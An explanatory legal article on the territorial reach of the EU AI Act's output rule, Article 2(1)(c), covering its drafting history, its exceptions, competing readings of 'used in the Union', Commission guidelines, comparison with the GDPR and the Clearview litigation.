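# The EU AI Act's Reach over Foreign AI Systems Whose Outputs Are Used in the Union

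## What does the output rule say, and why was it written?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies directly, without the need for national laws. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems in areas like recruitment and credit scoring. It requires disclosure when people talk to a machine or look at synthetic images, and places few requirements on most other systems. Most of these rules concern systems sold or run inside the EU. Article 2(1)(c), the output rule, also covers companies and public bodies outside the EU when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union", even if the system itself is never sold or run there.

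### The outsourcing case

*Recital 22*, in the European Commission's online text, explains the rule with an example of outsourcing. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles. They guide interpretation but impose no obligations by themselves.) A company established in the EU hires a contractor in a third country, meaning any country outside the Union, for work that involves a high-risk AI system. The company lawfully collects data in the Union and sends them to the contractor, which processes them with the system and returns only the result.

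To add detail to the recital's example, suppose a retailer in Lyon sends the contractor four hundred job applications and gets back a ranked list. The applicants live in France and the retailer acts on the ranking, but the software never leaves the contractor's servers.

Without the output rule, the contractor would have no obligations under the Act because of how the Act defines its terms. "Placing on the market" means making an AI system available on the Union market for the first time. The contractor has not done that, since the retailer receives a list and no access to the software. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for one's own use in the Union. The contractor has supplied the system to nobody in the Union and uses it abroad. The list is an "output", which the Act does not define separately, but its definition of an AI system gives "predictions,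 content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples.

The retailer's position is less clear than the recital suggests. The Act covers every deployer in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the "Article 50 guidelines") tie "authority" to responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, and do not require technical control. On that view, a company is still a deployer if contractors operate a system on its behalf and under its control, but not if it merely commissions an advertising agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. So if the retailer had told the contractor to rank the applicants with that particular system, the Act might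 cover the retailer even without the output rule. It would still not cover the contractor or whoever built the software without that rule.

Recital 22 says the Act covers foreign AI systems whose outputs are used in the Union to prevent circumvention and to protect people located in the Union. Without this rule, a firm that found the high-risk requirements costly could circumvent them by buying rankings produced abroad instead of buying ranking software.

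### The routes into the Act

*Article 2* lists everyone to whom the Act applies. The first three entries do most of the work:

- Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, or put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever those providers are based. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge.
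- Under Article 2(1)(b), it covers deployers established or located in the Union.
- Under Article 2(1)(c), it covers providers and deployers established or located in a third country, where the output of the system "is used in the Union".

The remaining entries deal with importers, distributors, product manufacturers, authorised representatives and affected persons.

A Californian company that sells recruitment software to French employers is therefore covered by (a), without the output rule. The output rule, (c), adds cases where neither the system nor the people running it have any presence in the Union and only the system's output enters it. In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, the legal scholar Bartylla regards (a) and (b) as ordinary product safety law and (c) as something new. "Long-arm statute" is an American term for a law that gives a court jurisdiction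 over defendants in other places.

The wording of (c) is also much wider than the situation it was written to address. It requires only a third-country provider or deployer, an AI system, and an output used in the Union. It does not require a contract, a client in the EU or data sent from the EU, and it is not limited to high-risk systems.

The output rule in point (c) is narrower than point (a) in one respect. Point (a) mentions general-purpose AI models, the large models on which developers build chatbots and many other products. Point (c) mentions only AI systems, so Bartylla reads it as not covering general-purpose models. On that reading, a foreign laboratory that never offers its model in the Union does not take on the Act's duties for such models just because another foreign firm builds a system on it and sends the outputs to Europe. The firm may well be covered for its system. The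 laboratory becomes responsible for the model under point (a) once it places the model on the Union market.

The Act's definition of "provider" fits (c) poorly. A provider must place a system on the market or put it into service, and "the market" here means the Union market. Read literally, the definition hardly covers a developer whose system never enters the Union, so half of (c) would apply to almost nobody. Nobody seems to want that result. Recital 22 plainly covers providers whose systems stay abroad, and so do the Article 50 guidelines. The sensible reading is that "provider" in (c) means someone who would be one if the system were on the Union market. Still, the definitions were written for products that cross borders, and the same problem recurs in the duties discussed below.

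### How the wording came about

The output rule was already in the AI Act when the Commission proposed it in April 2021. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that proposal beside the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The proposed rule covered "providers and users" based outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union" ("users" later became "deployers"). Its recital gave the same outsourcing example but added the condition that the effects of the high-risk system "impact natural persons located in the Union".

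The member states' governments settled their position in late 2022. Their text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept "is used in the Union" in both the article and the recital. It dropped the recital's condition about effects, so the example there no longer depended on any consequence for people in Europe.

Parliament wanted a narrower test, so its Amendment 146 replaced "is used" with "is intended to be used" in the article itself, and Amendment 30 made the same change in the recital. Parliament also proposed an export rule, Amendment 147, which would have applied the Act to providers that market banned systems outside the EU if the provider or distributor is located inside it. The final Article 2 does not include the export rule.

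In the final text of 2024, the article uses the Commission and Council's wording, "is used in the Union", while Recital 22 uses Parliament's, "intended to be used in the Union". The recital also follows the Council in leaving out the condition about effects. Bartylla places this split in the trilogue, the closing negotiations between the three institutions, and knows of no stated reason for it. A supplier that did not know its output would be used in the Union therefore falls within the article but arguably outside the recital, and how far the recital can narrow the article is disputed.

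Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not settle the point. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in dozens of places. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. In Article 2, it replaced paragraphs 2 and 7, on certain regulated products and on data protection, and added a paragraph 13 on overlaps with product safety law. It did not change paragraph 1, so the output rule remains as lawmakers adopted it in 2024.

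### Exceptions

Two exceptions deal specifically with foreign systems. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to a system that is neither on the market nor in service in the Union if its output is used there "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. A European army can therefore buy AI-processed satellite analysis from an American firm without making the firm subject to the Act. Because the use must be exclusive, the exception would no longer apply if a police force also used the analysis in ordinary criminal investigations.

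Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI systems under arrangements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the Union or its member states. Without this exemption, a foreign police force that sent a European colleague an AI-generated match could become a deployer under EU law. The exemption applies only if the foreign country or organisation provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The Commission and the Council had proposed no such condition, while Parliament had asked for a stricter one, requiring either a formal EU decision that the country's data protection is adequate or an international agreement with its own safeguards. Recital 22 says that the bodies that supervise law enforcement authorities under the Act should assess the safeguards, and it extends the exemption, where relevant, to entities that a foreign state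 has entrusted with specific tasks. The European authorities that receive the output remain accountable for how they use it.

Some of the Act's general exceptions also help foreign operators. The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to their output. It imposes no deployer duties on individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. Open-source systems are exempt unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under the bans or the transparency rules.

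### What follows from being in scope

Article 2 determines whom the Act covers, but most of their obligations come from other articles. For example, a Canadian firm that uses AI to forecast warehouse stock for a Danish client is in scope because the client uses the output in the Union. But the Act's bans, high-risk requirements and transparency duties do not apply, because stock forecasting is neither a banned practice nor a high-risk use and involves no chatbot or synthetic media. Most systems are in this position, as the Council of the European Union acknowledged in a recital of its 2022 draft. The Council added in the same recital that authorities may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk, so being in scope can still have consequences for these systems.

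The one general duty, in Article 4, applies to every provider and deployer in scope and concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to work sensibly with AI. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. As Article 4 is worded, the duty applies to the Canadian firm.

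The specific duties start on different dates, several of which the Omnibus changed:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
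| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content (Article 50(2)) | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation; labels on deep fakes and some public-interest texts (Article 50(3) and (4)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |
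| High-risk requirements for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk requirements include risk management, control of training data, technical documentation and human oversight. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act already covers the contractor that ranks applicants for the Lyon retailer, but the requirements lawmakers had in mind when they wrote recital 22 will not apply to it for another year.

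The Article 50 guidelines are the main official aid for interpreting the transparency duties. They are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission postponed their formal adoption until every language version was ready. Its web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

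Some of these duties are hard to apply when only a system's output reaches the Union. The new bans on intimate images forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it, but a recital of the Digital Omnibus limits the bans on providers to the first two acts. Under the strict definitions, a foreign provider whose system reaches Europe only through its output has done neither. A foreign deployer who makes such images has used the system, which the ban clearly covers.

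Under the transitional reliefs, a high-risk system already on the Union market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus sets the relevant date as the day the first unit entered the Union market. A system that the Act reaches only through its output has no such date. On a literal reading, a vendor that sold its ranking software in France before December 2027 could carry on unchanged, while a contractor abroad that had run the same software for years would have to comply at once. A court might well extend the relief to the contractor, but it would have to go beyond the text.

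## When is an output "used in the Union"?

The AI Act does not define "used", but often that hardly matters. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide with evidence from four African countries, gives the examples of a risk score produced in Lagos for a lender in the EU and a recruitment ranking produced in Johannesburg for an employer in the EU. Few people would doubt that the lender and the employer use those outputs in the Union. Doubts arise when an output reaches people its makers did not expect, or when it stays abroad but affects someone in Europe.

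### A logo made in Britain

In *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, the lawyers Hickman and Harper give an example of an output supplied outside the Union and later used in it. A British design company makes logos with commercially available AI image generators. A Moroccan business hires the company, receives a logo, and later opens an office in France and uses the logo to market its services there.

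The design company uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of business, so it is a deployer. The logo is "content", which makes it an output, and the client uses it in France. Article 2(1)(c) sets no further condition, so on a literal reading the company is in scope, even though it did not know about the French office. A contract forbidding the client to use the logo in the EU would not have changed this if the client had used it there anyway. Hickman and Harper conclude that every organisation in the world that provides or deploys AI risks falling within the Act for reasons it often cannot control.

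The design company would have very few obligations if it were in scope. Making logos is neither a banned practice nor a high-risk use. The duty to mark synthetic images in machine-readable form falls on providers, here the developer of the image generator. Deployers must label deep fakes, but the Act defines these as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, and an ordinary logo does neither. That leaves only the AI literacy duty, in its softened form.

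Small changes to the facts would make the consequences more serious. If the client had ordered an advertisement in which a synthetic film star praises its services, the company, if in scope, would have to label the film star as artificial. If the image generator were on sale only in Britain, and its developer had no customers in the EU and had never heard of the Moroccan client, the use of a single logo in Lille could still, on the literal reading, oblige the developer to build machine-readable marking into its product.

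### Does intent matter?

The wording of the article supports the literal reading, and so does the drafting history, since Parliament's proposal to write intent into the article failed. The literal reading also protects people well, because an unlabelled film star deceives a viewer in Lille whatever the design company intended. But it does little for the other purpose in recital 22, preventing circumvention, because a company that takes an order from Morocco isn't circumventing anything. Under this reading, as *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out, developers would also have to anticipate, while still building a system, whether anyone will later use its results in the EU. In many cases it is also hard to tell whether a result came from an AI system or from a person.

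That last difficulty suggests a way around the rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the Act, considers putting a human decision-maker between the system and the Union, so that the result sent to the Union is arguably a human's work. For example, a recruiter at the contractor abroad could look over the ranking, swap two names and sign it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* takes a stricter view: an output may still be in use where it informs or supports a human decision. The Act's definition of an AI system favours this view because it counts recommendations among the outputs, and people consider recommendations before deciding.

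The main alternative to the literal reading relies on the phrase "intended to be used in the Union" in recital 22. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter on AI systems that companies keep for themselves, cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that recitals can clarify a provision but cannot override it. Supporters of the intent reading therefore have to argue that "is used" is unclear enough to need the recital to interpret it. The words are unclear about where use happens and who does the using, but it is harder to read intent into them, especially as lawmakers had the recital's wording in front of them and left it out of the article. Practitioners already mix up the two texts. For example, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) attributes the recital's "intended to be used" to Article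 2(1)(c).

If intent does count, Bartylla would not look to the provider's, because providers generally do not care what happens to their systems' outputs. That leaves the deployer or the private user, for whom Bartylla would accept knowledge as enough. On this view, nearly all of them would know that they are using an output in the EU. That is true of a company that acts on its own system's results, but less true of the design company, which hands its output to a client and may never see it again. The intent reading would leave the design company out of scope, since it expected the logo to stay in Morocco.

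An intent test would also reward companies for not asking where their outputs will be used. A contractor that sells applicant rankings through a broker in Singapore, and never asks where the applicants will work, does not intend the rankings to be used in the Union. Hickman and Harper expect disputes over how much intent the rule would require and how to prove it.

### Bartylla's test

Bartylla treats two situations separately. In one, "AI outsourcing", which is the situation in recital 22, a person in the Union receives the output of a system that someone else runs abroad. Bartylla asks whether supplying the system itself to that person would have counted as placing it on the Union market. It would have in the case of the Lyon retailer that buys a ranking of job applicants.

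In "AI offshoring", whoever wants the output runs the system themselves, outside the Union. A company might use AI at its foreign headquarters to assess applicants for a job in the EU. A foreign dating app with users in the EU might match them with the help of a biometric categorisation system that the Act prohibits. An obvious test would be whether the activity puts someone in the Union at risk. Bartylla rejects it for most cases and proposes three steps:

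1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is.
2. Otherwise, if another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the Union only when the activity falls within that law's own territorial scope.
3. If no such law exists, the output is used where the affected person is.

Under the rule on physical environments, the output of an AI system that regulates the temperature of a server farm abroad is not used in the Union, because the temperature changes only abroad. This follows the words of the Act, but the result is awkward because the system may endanger critical services for people in the EU.

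The test depends mainly on its reference to other EU law, because laws on data protection, banking and discrimination already cover many of the activities that the AI Act regulates. These laws often exclude foreign businesses that did not seek European customers. EU banking rules, for instance, do not cover a relationship that the customer alone initiated. So if a resident of Vienna approached a bank in Singapore unprompted, the bank's credit scoring would fall outside those rules and, under this test, outside the output rule.

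The affected person's location is the deciding factor only in the remaining cases, mainly those involving the transparency duties and AI used in arbitration. Bartylla accepts that EU law will apply very broadly in those cases.

Two of Bartylla's three reasons for looking to other EU law before considering the affected person are consistency and foreseeability. Lawmakers have already balanced the protection of people in the EU against the freedom to do business across borders, as with the GDPR's targeting test, and nothing suggests that they wanted the AI Act to upset that balance. The phrase "used in the Union" also governs very different activities, and companies can more easily foresee how it applies if its interpretation follows older laws they already know.

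The remaining reason comes from Article 2(1)(g), which applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". Parliament proposed this entry and expressly limited it to systems on the market or in service in the EU, so it did not extend the Act to other systems. The final text dropped the limit, but Bartylla sees no sign of a change in policy and notes that the entry, unlike (a) and (c), does not mention foreign providers. If the affected person's location decided every case under (c), then (c) would cover systems that lawmakers had kept out of (g). This is the weakest of the reasons, since one could equally read the deletion as a change of policy.

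The test is more predictable than the literal reading, but it also has gaps. Credit scoring involves both personal data and lending, so the GDPR and banking law may both cover the bank in Singapore and lead to opposite results. Judges would also have to decide, law by law, which risks are "essentially similar". The result in the logo case depends on whether it is treated as outsourcing or analysed under the three steps. If it is treated as outsourcing, it falls outside the rule, because supplying an image generator to a business in Morocco would not have placed the generator on the Union market. Under the three steps, however, a deep fake made for the same client would be used in France as soon as people there saw it.

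Whatever test applies, Bartylla would excuse some providers because Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on Charter rights to be proportionate. The person who uses the output triggers the rule, but the consequences fall mainly on the provider, who is liable for someone else's act. Bartylla considers this disproportionate where the provider has done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of the EU, for example by building warnings into the system. The argument concerns providers, but it would apply at least as well to a design company that had forbidden use in the EU by contract.

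Authorities may require more than a clause in the terms of service barring use in the Union. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address a similar case, in which a provider prohibits high-risk uses. According to the draft, a clause in the terms of service is insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. Authorities could apply the same reasoning to a provider that barred European use while advertising in French and German newspapers.

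### What the Commission has said

In July 2026, the European Commission addressed this question in two paragraphs of its Article 50 guidelines. Faegre Drinker lists the territorial passage among the changes from the May draft.

Paragraph 10 confirms that the Act covers providers outside the Union if the output of their system is used there. It adds that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the obligations of third-country providers whose interactive or generative systems are neither on the market nor in service in the Union. This does not limit the powers of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems against the Act, to consider the outputs non-compliant.

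Under paragraph 13, the transparency duties bind a deployer outside the Union if it "foresees dissemination and use of the AI outputs in the Union". The Commission's examples are directing or authorising distribution in the Union, which includes posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet. The duties do not bind deployers when the content reaches audiences in the Union "through channels that are unforeseeable and outside their control".

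Both paragraphs limit duties without changing the Act's scope. Faegre Drinker summarises the Commission as saying that incidental use should not bring a provider or deployer "into scope", which goes further than the text. In the logo case, the developer that sells its image generator only in Britain may well be in scope but would not have to mark its images merely because one turned up in Lille. The design company would not have to label even an advertisement showing a synthetic film star, provided it could not foresee that the client would take the advertisement to France.

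That proviso is hard to meet. If the design company posts the advertisement on its own website, the Commission treats it as foreseeing use in the Union. If the Moroccan client posts it with the company's agreement, the company has arguably authorised worldwide distribution, including in the Union. Most advertisements end up online, so few commercial deep fakes will escape the duty for long. The Commission's test is easier to satisfy than a test of intent, since a company can foresee a use it does not want. It is narrower than Bartylla's third step, under which it would be enough that the affected person is in the Union, at least before any intent requirement is added.

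The reservation about market surveillance authorities is puzzling because an authority could apparently find an unmarked image non-compliant even though its provider had no duty to mark it. The Commission does not explain what the consequences would be or who would face them.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they cover only Article 50. The question matters most for high-risk systems, such as those that rank applicants or score borrowers, but there is less guidance on them. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems covers only whether a system belongs in that category. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the target for a final version was the end of 2026. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on how responsibilities pass along the chain from developer to user. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported the Commission's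 latest step, a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain deployers of high-risk systems must carry out.

In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* still found little authoritative guidance on incidental access, secondary use and dashboards shared across a corporate group. Suppose a multinational scores all its staff in Chicago, and a manager in Munich can open the scores but never has. The Article 50 guidelines suggest looking at what the company could foresee, but an authority dealing with a high-risk system would be free to disagree.

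### Can a foreign developer be a "provider"?

All these readings assume that a system can have a provider even if it never enters the Union. A strict reading of the Act's definition of "provider" rules that out. Most of the high-risk requirements fall on providers. On the strict reading, the contractor that ranks applicants for the Lyon retailer would have a deployer's duties, but no one would have a provider's duties, so buying rankings from abroad would remain an easy way around the Act.

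Commentators mostly ignore the problem. Hickman and Harper describe the provider as the organisation that first develops a system under its own name, and count use of the output in the EU as one way it can come within the Act. The European Commission begins paragraph 10 with the statutory definition, adding "Union" before "market", then discusses providers whose systems are not on that market.

Whether (c) covers a vendor that supplies a system outside the Union depends partly on what it means to put a system into service. The Act defines this as supplying it for first use, either "directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". The words "in the Union" may apply to both halves of that phrase or only to "own use", and Pistillo regards their meaning as unsettled. If they apply only to "own use", a vendor that supplies a deployer in Ohio has put its system into service and is a provider,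 so (c) applies to it once the output is used in the Union. Even this reading does not cover a contractor that builds its own system and runs it abroad, because that is own use outside the Union.

Bartylla's hypothetical question could fill this gap, although Bartylla devised it to define "used". Under it, the contractor would count as a provider if handing its system to the retailer would have placed it on the Union market. A court would probably accept a solution like this, since EU courts avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

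The timing of providers' transparency duties would still be a problem. According to the Article 50 guidelines, providers must meet these duties no later than when they place a system on the market or put it into service. A system that reaches the Union only through its output is never placed on the market or put into service there. The natural substitute is the first use of its output in the Union, but a provider that learns of this use afterwards cannot redesign the system in time.

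### Systems that companies keep to themselves

AI companies often work with their strongest systems long before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo asks whether the output rule applies to such a system if it stays abroad. In this scenario, a foreign company develops a highly capable AI system and uses it outside the EU to speed up or automate its own AI research. It shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them in their work but have no access to the system. If they did have access, the company might be putting the system into service in the Union, which would bring it under Article 2(1)(a) instead.

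Pistillo thinks (c) could cover this company. Neither the definition of an AI system nor the Act's description of outputs distinguishes released from unreleased systems. The case also passes most of the tests above. The company sends the results to Europe deliberately, so it makes little difference whether the rule requires intent, foresight or neither. Bartylla's three steps are harder to apply, because it is unclear who the "affected person" of a research result would be.

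Even so, the company might have few duties under the Act. Automating AI research is not in itself a high-risk use under Annex III. The duties aimed at the dangers of very capable AI, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, apply to providers of general-purpose models, and (c) mentions only systems. Pistillo argues that a model can come into scope another way. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system places the model on the market once that system is on the market or in service. But if "in service" means in service in the Union, a system that stays abroad does not meet the condition. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Research that goes into the company's next product may well be essential to providing it.

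Two research exceptions could exempt the company from the Act entirely. The exception for scientific research, in Article 2(6), covers only systems and models built and deployed for that "sole purpose". A general-purpose system that also writes marketing copy or reviews contracts does not qualify. According to the Commission, the transparency duties apply again if anyone uses such a system's output for other purposes, so whether they apply could depend on what the staff in the EU do with the output.

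The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year and treats scaling up production as product research. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small in scale and not aimed at products. Training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would qualify, as would much of the research into how models work internally, but making training runs more efficient would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful criterion, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is also doubtful, because a basic finding may later shape a product. On either criterion, a system that a company uses to build its next commercial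 model looks product-oriented.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is released or put into service. In Pistillo's example, it could cover the next model while the company is developing it, but not the use of the existing system to do research. Stakeholders have asked for clearer rules on both exceptions, particularly in pre-clinical research and product development, according to the Commission's list of planned guidance in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

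## Does the rule reach further than the GDPR, and can it be enforced abroad?

People often compare the output rule with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018 and also binds companies with no office in Europe. Under Article 3 of the GDPR, a company's handling of personal data falls within the law in any of three situations:

- The company has an establishment in the EU, such as a branch, and handles the data in the context of that establishment's activities.
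- It has no establishment there, but it offers goods or services to people in the EU, paid or free, and handles their data in connection with the offer.
- It has no establishment there, but it monitors how people behave in the EU.

An offer counts only if the company targets people in the EU, meaning that it deliberately directs its business at them. Privacy World's *Article 3(2) of the GDPR and the second criterion* lists signs of targeting, such as naming EU countries, using their currency, delivering there or paying search engines for advertising. It also quotes recital 23 of the GDPR, under which the "mere accessibility" of a website in the Union is not enough to show it.

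The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, interprets these tests in *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019). According to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Final Version of Guidelines on the GDPR's Territorial Scope*, the board counts a foreign seller as targeting people in the EU only if it does so intentionally, not inadvertently or incidentally. Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* adds that the tests apply to each processing activity separately. A Brazilian company may therefore be subject to the GDPR for its European newsletter but not for its payroll at home.

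### Three cases

Suppose a software company in Texas employs programmers who work from home in Poland, and an AI system scores their productivity from their keystrokes. The GDPR covers the scoring because the company is monitoring behaviour in the EU. Yusifli (2024), in *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thinks the AI Act applies too, since the employer uses the system on workers in the EU. The Act's application is less obvious if managers read the scores and set bonuses in Texas, but under Bartylla's test this would probably count as use in the Union because the GDPR covers the activity.

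The company would then have duties under both laws. Under the GDPR, it needs a legal ground for collecting the data and must tell the programmers about it. Under the AI Act, as Yusifli notes, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on the workers. That duty now starts in December 2027. The Act already bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

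In the second case, a Canadian firm uses an AI system to analyse weather and power flows and advises a Belgian grid operator which lines to switch off before a storm. The GDPR does not apply because the firm handles no personal data. But the operator uses the firm's recommendations in Belgium, so the output rule covers the firm. In electricity supply, the high-risk requirements also apply if the system serves as a safety component, which may be true of a system that prevents overloads but not of one that forecasts prices.

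In the third case, a pottery in Kyoto that uses no AI has a German-language website, charges in euros and ships to Munich. The GDPR covers its customer records because it is targeting people in the EU, but the AI Act does not apply to it.

Neither law's scope therefore contains the other's, and the results can differ even when a business uses both AI and personal data. If the pottery sold only in Japanese and in yen, and a collector in Vienna happened to find it and order a bowl, the GDPR would not cover the sale. But if an AI system had written the product descriptions the collector read in Vienna, the output rule, read literally, would cover the pottery as a deployer, though with hardly any duties.

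### Which law is broader?

Hickman and Harper consider the output rule broader than the GDPR. In their view, the GDPR covers a foreign company only if it has tried to do something at least partly aimed at the EU, whereas the output rule requires no such attempt. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the Commission's draft, which they said applied outside the EU but "not to the same extent as the GDPR". The draft already contained the words "is used in the Union", so later changes do not explain the disagreement.

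They differ partly because they were asking different questions. Hickman and Harper ask how slight a connection with the EU can bring a company into scope. Siegmann and Anderljung ask how much of the world market a law affects, because that influences whether companies adopt EU rules everywhere. Almost every business handles personal data, but far fewer develop or use AI. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite the Commission's estimate that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

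But Siegmann and Anderljung also overstate the GDPR's scope. They write that a website must have a GDPR-compliant version unless it intentionally blocks visitors from the EU, a claim that is hard to reconcile with recital 23 of the GDPR. For foreign sellers, Hickman and Harper are right that the output rule, read literally, requires less connection to the EU than the GDPR does.

Their argument is weaker for monitoring, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The American company has collected tens of billions of face images from the internet and sells searches of them to police forces and security agencies. According to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and its former chief executive said the company could not tell from a photo whether someone was French. The UK's Upper Tribunal nevertheless held in *The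 Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) that the GDPR and its British counterpart cover the company. The tribunal decided that automatically collecting and sorting data for later profiling can count as monitoring even if no human is watching, and that the law also covers companies whose processing relates to monitoring by their customers.

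The GDPR can thus cover a company that has made no particular effort to reach Europeans, while the output rule might not. When Clearview sends a search result to a police force in Florida, the police use the output in Florida, even if the face belongs to someone in Paris. Bartylla's test could still cover Clearview, since it refers to the GDPR's scope. Whether the rule covers Clearview matters because the AI Act bans the use of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet.

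The European Commission's Article 50 guidelines bring the output rule closer to the GDPR by excusing foreign companies from the transparency duties when use in the Union is incidental. The EDPB similarly excludes incidental targeting, in which case the GDPR does not apply at all. On deep fakes, the Commission goes further than the GDPR. A Korean agency that posts a synthetic video of a singer on its Korean-language website would not be targeting people in the EU under the GDPR, but on the Commission's reading of the AI Act it must still label the video.

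### May the EU regulate conduct abroad?

Under international law, a state may make rules for conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection with that conduct. But it needs the other country's consent to enforce those rules there, for example by seizing servers or collecting fines.

One possible connection is the effect that foreign conduct has at home. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in competition law in its 2017 *Intel* judgment, for conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union. The reasoning arguably supports the output rule, because an unfair ranking harms an applicant in Lyon in the same way whether the software runs in France or India. The aim of preventing circumvention also supports the rule.

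The argument against such reach is that a company may have to obey several countries' laws at once, including laws made by legislatures in which its own country has no say. Siegmann and Anderljung also accept that it was reasonable for EU policymakers to give data protection law this reach, but think that the safety and interests of EU consumers most likely do not require it for AI. The outsourcing case answers them fairly well, because the software is outside the EU but the people it assesses are in it. The literal reading of the rule is harder to defend. If a British designer's logo turns up in Lille, the effect is neither foreseeable nor substantial, and a court that applied the *Intel* conditions to the AI Act would probably reject jurisdiction.

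Clearview raised a related objection based on comity, the respect that one state's courts show for the sovereign acts of other states. It argued that regulating its work would interfere with the foreign governments it serves. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the exclusion Clearview relied on covers only activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves.

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states takes it outside the law. The charity Privacy International, which supports the regulator, argues that private companies cannot rely on the immunity of the governments they serve.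 No reports of a judgment had appeared by early December. A British ruling would not bind EU courts, but the court would be interpreting the EU's text as well as the British one.

### Fines, powers and representatives

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the transparency duties and most high-risk duties, it is €15 million or 3 per cent. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. A contractor with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €300,000 for failing to meet the high-risk requirements.

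Market surveillance authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can file one. They can demand documents, order changes to a system, and have it withdrawn from the market or recalled. The Commission's AI Office does this work when the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on come from the same provider.

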